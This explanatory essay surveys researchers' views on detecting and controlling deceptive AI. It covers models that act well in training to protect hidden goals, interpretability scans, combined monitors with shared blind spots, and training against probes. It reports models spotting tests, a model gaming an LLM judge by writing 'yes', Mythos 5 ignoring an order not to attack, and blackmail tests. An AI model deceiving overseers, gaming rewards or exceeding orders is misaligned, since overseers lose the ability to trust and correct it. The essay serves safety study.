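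Hubinger's greatest concern is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward a model for acquiring money and influence and for staying in operation, whatever its final aim. He thinks that with enough of this training, a model may come to pursue lasting goals of its own instead of playing a character it learned from text. A model with the wrong goals would then have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed them. If it succeeded, it would earn full reward, and the training would not correct its goals.

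Early in 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. He had put the chance that pretraining alone would produce a dangerous model at 5–10%, but by 2025 he had lowered it to 1–5% because larger models had not turned out to be dangerous in that way. Evidence on long tasks was still missing because developers had done little training on them.

Some of the favourable conditions he described have since weakened. In 2025 badly behaved models usually wrote their intentions in their reasoning, and testers could fool them with invented scenarios. AISI found that newer models are harder to monitor, and these models also suspect more often that they are being tested. Good results from the same tests are therefore weaker evidence than they were a year ago, though this does not show that the newer models have hidden goals.

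### A scan for models

Hubinger's worry is also an argument for studying models' internals. A more capable model may be better at acting well in a test, but it isn't clear that it will be better at not thinking about the test. Dario Amodei makes the fullest case for relying on this difference in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares trying to discover whether a model is deceptive from its answers to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but which no one would rely on.

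He hopes instead for something like a medical scan that would be very likely to find many kinds of problem, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that let users get around safety training. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. As early evidence, he cites an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others had to find it. More than one succeeded, some using tools for reading the model's internals.

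Amodei wrote in April 2025 that he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but feared that extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He wanted export controls on chips to give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to improve the scan. He thought the work would still have some value if the scan came late, because interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter" and each advance lets developers find more problems.

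Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That date is now very close, and the goal is hard to check. Developers can plant faults in a model and count how many a scan finds, but to work out what share of all problems it finds, they would need to know how many it missed.

### Several imperfect methods

Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, but he no longer does. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who hold this view judge the flaws of behavioural tests more strictly than those of interpretability. A model can fake its answers, but tools that read its activations also make errors, and a search that finds no deception may have missed it. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability,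 and doubts that current lines of research will meet it for a superintelligence.

Nanda therefore wants developers to combine methods. They could have another AI read a model's written reasoning, or edit the reasoning so that the model concludes it is not in a test. They could ask several copies the same question without letting them coordinate their answers, and offer a model staged opportunities to misbehave. Probes and other internal tools would add information that these methods miss. He told 80,000 Hours that if developers get the early stages right, they can be fairly confident that a system is not sabotaging them.

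For superintelligence, Nanda sees only three options: not building it, relying on earlier AIs to discover better safeguards, or going ahead without reliable ones. He and Soares are both pessimistic about controlling a superintelligence with present methods. They differ more over how much people can gain from imperfect control of the systems that come first.

### When 99.9% is not enough

A rule with rare exceptions becomes less reassuring the more often a model acts. Suppose a model follows a safety rule in 99.9% of its actions, and whether it follows the rule in one action has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through n actions without an exception is

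0.999ⁿ

If a model breaks a rule once in every 1,000 actions on average, and each action is independent, its chance of never breaking the rule is 90% over 100 actions, 37% over 1,000 and less than 0.01% over 10,000. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 actions, it could break the rule only about once in 100,000 actions.

Real exceptions are not independent. If they all come from one unusual kind of request, most users will never see any, but someone who discovers that kind of request can cause a failure every time. A model that looks for ways around an obstacle may find the exceptions too. Most exceptions do little harm. But if one action in 1,000 is an exception, and one exception in 1,000 does irreversible harm, the model has about a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm in 1,000 actions and a 63% chance in a million.

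Current models can do much worse than 99.9%, as Mythos 5 did when it sometimes ignored an explicit order not to attack. That rate comes from replays of a known attack, however, and does not apply to ordinary use. A commenter on Soares's essay thinks neural networks are sturdier than their strangest failures suggest. Some odd strings make models malfunction because the strings were almost absent from the training data, an ordinary programming oversight. Networks also often recover when researchers remove a part. This is reasonable evidence against constant breakdowns, but it does little to show whether a dangerous exception occurs once in a thousand actions or once in a million.

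The same figure came up in the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, where one commenter suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain deception. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for only about 20–50% of even the tiny parts they covered. Nanda added that the 99.9% might consist of a huge number of rules of thumb, each sensible by itself, and that he could not say what they would do together.

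Automated research could help with exceptions, because AI agents can run far more tests than people can. If a developer runs 300,000 independent tests and sees no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 100,000. Running that many tests is practical when each takes seconds, but much harder when the task is to run a business for a year. The result also applies only if the tests resemble real use and the model cannot tell tests from real use.

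### Layers that fail together

Combining safeguards can reduce risk enormously, provided they fail in different cases. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of dangerous actions are of a kind that no check can detect. Each check still misses 10% overall, but the combined figures are very different:

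| Number of checks | Missed by all, if failures are independent | Missed by all, with a shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

With the blind spot, three checks miss about 50 times as many dangerous actions as the simple calculation predicts. A developer who tested each check separately would find the same 10% miss rate with or without the blind spot. To notice the difference, the developer would have to count how often the checks fail together.

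A model that recognises tests creates a blind spot shared by all behavioural tests, because it may behave well in every one. Interpretability is valuable here even if it is no more accurate than the other methods. Steering revealed misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 that behavioural tests had missed, so the two methods did not share that weakness. But we can't tell from one success how often they fail together. Two probes trained on the same labelled examples, for instance, are likely to miss the same new kind of lie.

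Nanda's readers used chess as an analogy to debate this question. One compared safeguards to extra pieces and said he could beat Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, if it started without its queen. With a big enough advantage, a person can defeat a much stronger opponent. Others replied that Stockfish had not been prepared for such unequal games, and that a version of another program, Leela, trained to play without a queen, is much harder for people to beat. A superintelligence would also know that safeguards existed and could plan around them, and it might not follow the rules. The analogy supports Nanda's view that imperfect advantages are worth having, but nobody knows how large an advantage people would need.

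Many developers hope to use each generation of AI to monitor the next, which would be only slightly more capable. AI monitors can read far more than people can. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, so they may provide little more protection than a few. Monitors that come from different companies or use different kinds of evidence would probably share fewer weaknesses.

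### Training against the alarm

A measurement can stop being informative when developers train a model to score well on it. A commenter on Soares's essay gives a small example from his own work. He had one language model judge a second model's text by answering yes or no, and trained the second model to get more yeses. The judge turned out to be more likely to answer "yes" if the text contained that word. The second model first became more agreeable, then began every sentence with "yes", and eventually wrote almost nothing else.

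The usual remedy, a penalty for writing too differently from the original model, did not prevent this. After several yeses in a row, the original model gives another yes a high probability, so the repetition incurred little penalty. Stopping the training early hid the problem but left the model partly shaped by the faulty reward. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones worked better. The commenter takes this as evidence that developers can solve such problems with ordinary engineering. That may be true when the failure is as easy to see as a page of yeses, but a model that had learned to satisfy a lie detector might look honest.

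The danger depends on how developers use a warning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models are deceptive, and a probe flags 90 of them and none of the honest models. If the developer discards the flagged models, 910 remain, of which 10, or 1.1%, are deceptive. Suppose the developer instead retrains the flagged models until the probe stops flagging them, and half become honest while half learn to avoid detection. Then 55 of the 1,000 models, or 5.5%, are deceptive. In both cases the probe flags none of the models that are left. The 5.5% depends heavily on the invented figure of one half, and nobody knows what that figure would be for real models.

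In a milder case, training on near-copies of the blackmail test improved the model's score but not its wider conduct. Some researchers still think training against probes is a promising way to improve models, and it may be, if developers keep other probes in reserve. Those probes also become less useful if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes them.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that once people no longer understand what a model is doing, improving the model will be like raising the score on a test they cannot read and do not fully trust. He adds that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks that have no clear right answer.

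Automated research probably makes this problem worse. Agents that try thousands of training methods will find more ways to raise a score, including ways that do not improve the model. The agents' fixes for ten known failures held up in separate checks, so people can avoid the problem when they have good independent measurements, but it will be harder to avoid without them.

### Failures that people can see and survive

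Trial and error works only if people notice an error and can still correct it. Chris Olah once drew a chart of how difficult alignment might be, with levels that included building a steam engine and flying to the Moon in the Apollo programme. Hubinger places removing easily detected misbehaviour at the steam-engine level or below, and thinks developers could solve alignment if that were all it required. He thinks the real problem may well be as hard as Apollo.

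*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people would probably not manage even a problem of that difficulty unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. The steam engine took a long time to perfect. Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump in 1698, and boilers were still exploding and killing people in the nineteenth century. Engineers could learn from those explosions because each one was obvious and left the rest of the world intact.

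The Mythos 5 incident was this useful kind of failure, because AISI noticed it, it did no harm, and developers can now test later models for the same fault. But if Hubinger is right about models that behave well to protect their goals, the most important failures will stay hidden until it is too late to act. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) adds a simpler concern, that models are becoming better aligned but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. If failures become half as common but each does three times the damage, expected damage still rises by half.

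Developers can try to produce dangerous failures where they are survivable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Hubinger's description of model organisms as "a testing ground for iteration". He wants researchers to create models that acquire harmful goals through long tasks, and to practise on them before such models arise by accident. Researchers would need to predict the effects of training well enough to trust a method even when they could not check the finished model. This answers Soares's third obstacle directly but incompletely, because researchers would still be relying on the practice models to resemble the real one.

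Nanda, Hubinger and Soares disagree about how much automated researchers will help. Nanda says he can't predict what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" might discover, and doesn't rule out a breakthrough. Hubinger wants to automate as much alignment research as possible, but warns that people must first be able to trust the automated researchers, and that a race between companies may leave too little time for their work. Soares expects AIs to help build stronger models long before they can help align them. The results so far fit Hubinger's position best, because agents speed up trial and error on failures that people can already measure, but this does not reveal hidden failures.

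Another way to keep failures survivable is to restrict what an AI can do. One of Soares's commenters proposed keeping a highly capable but untrusted AI in a sealed computer system and letting out only results that people can verify, such as mathematical proofs that a separate program checks. People could then use a proof without trusting the AI's motives, and they might never have to give it the kind of power that Soares's dictator receives. But this would rule out most of what companies want from AI, because no program can verify a business strategy or a medical judgement in the same way.
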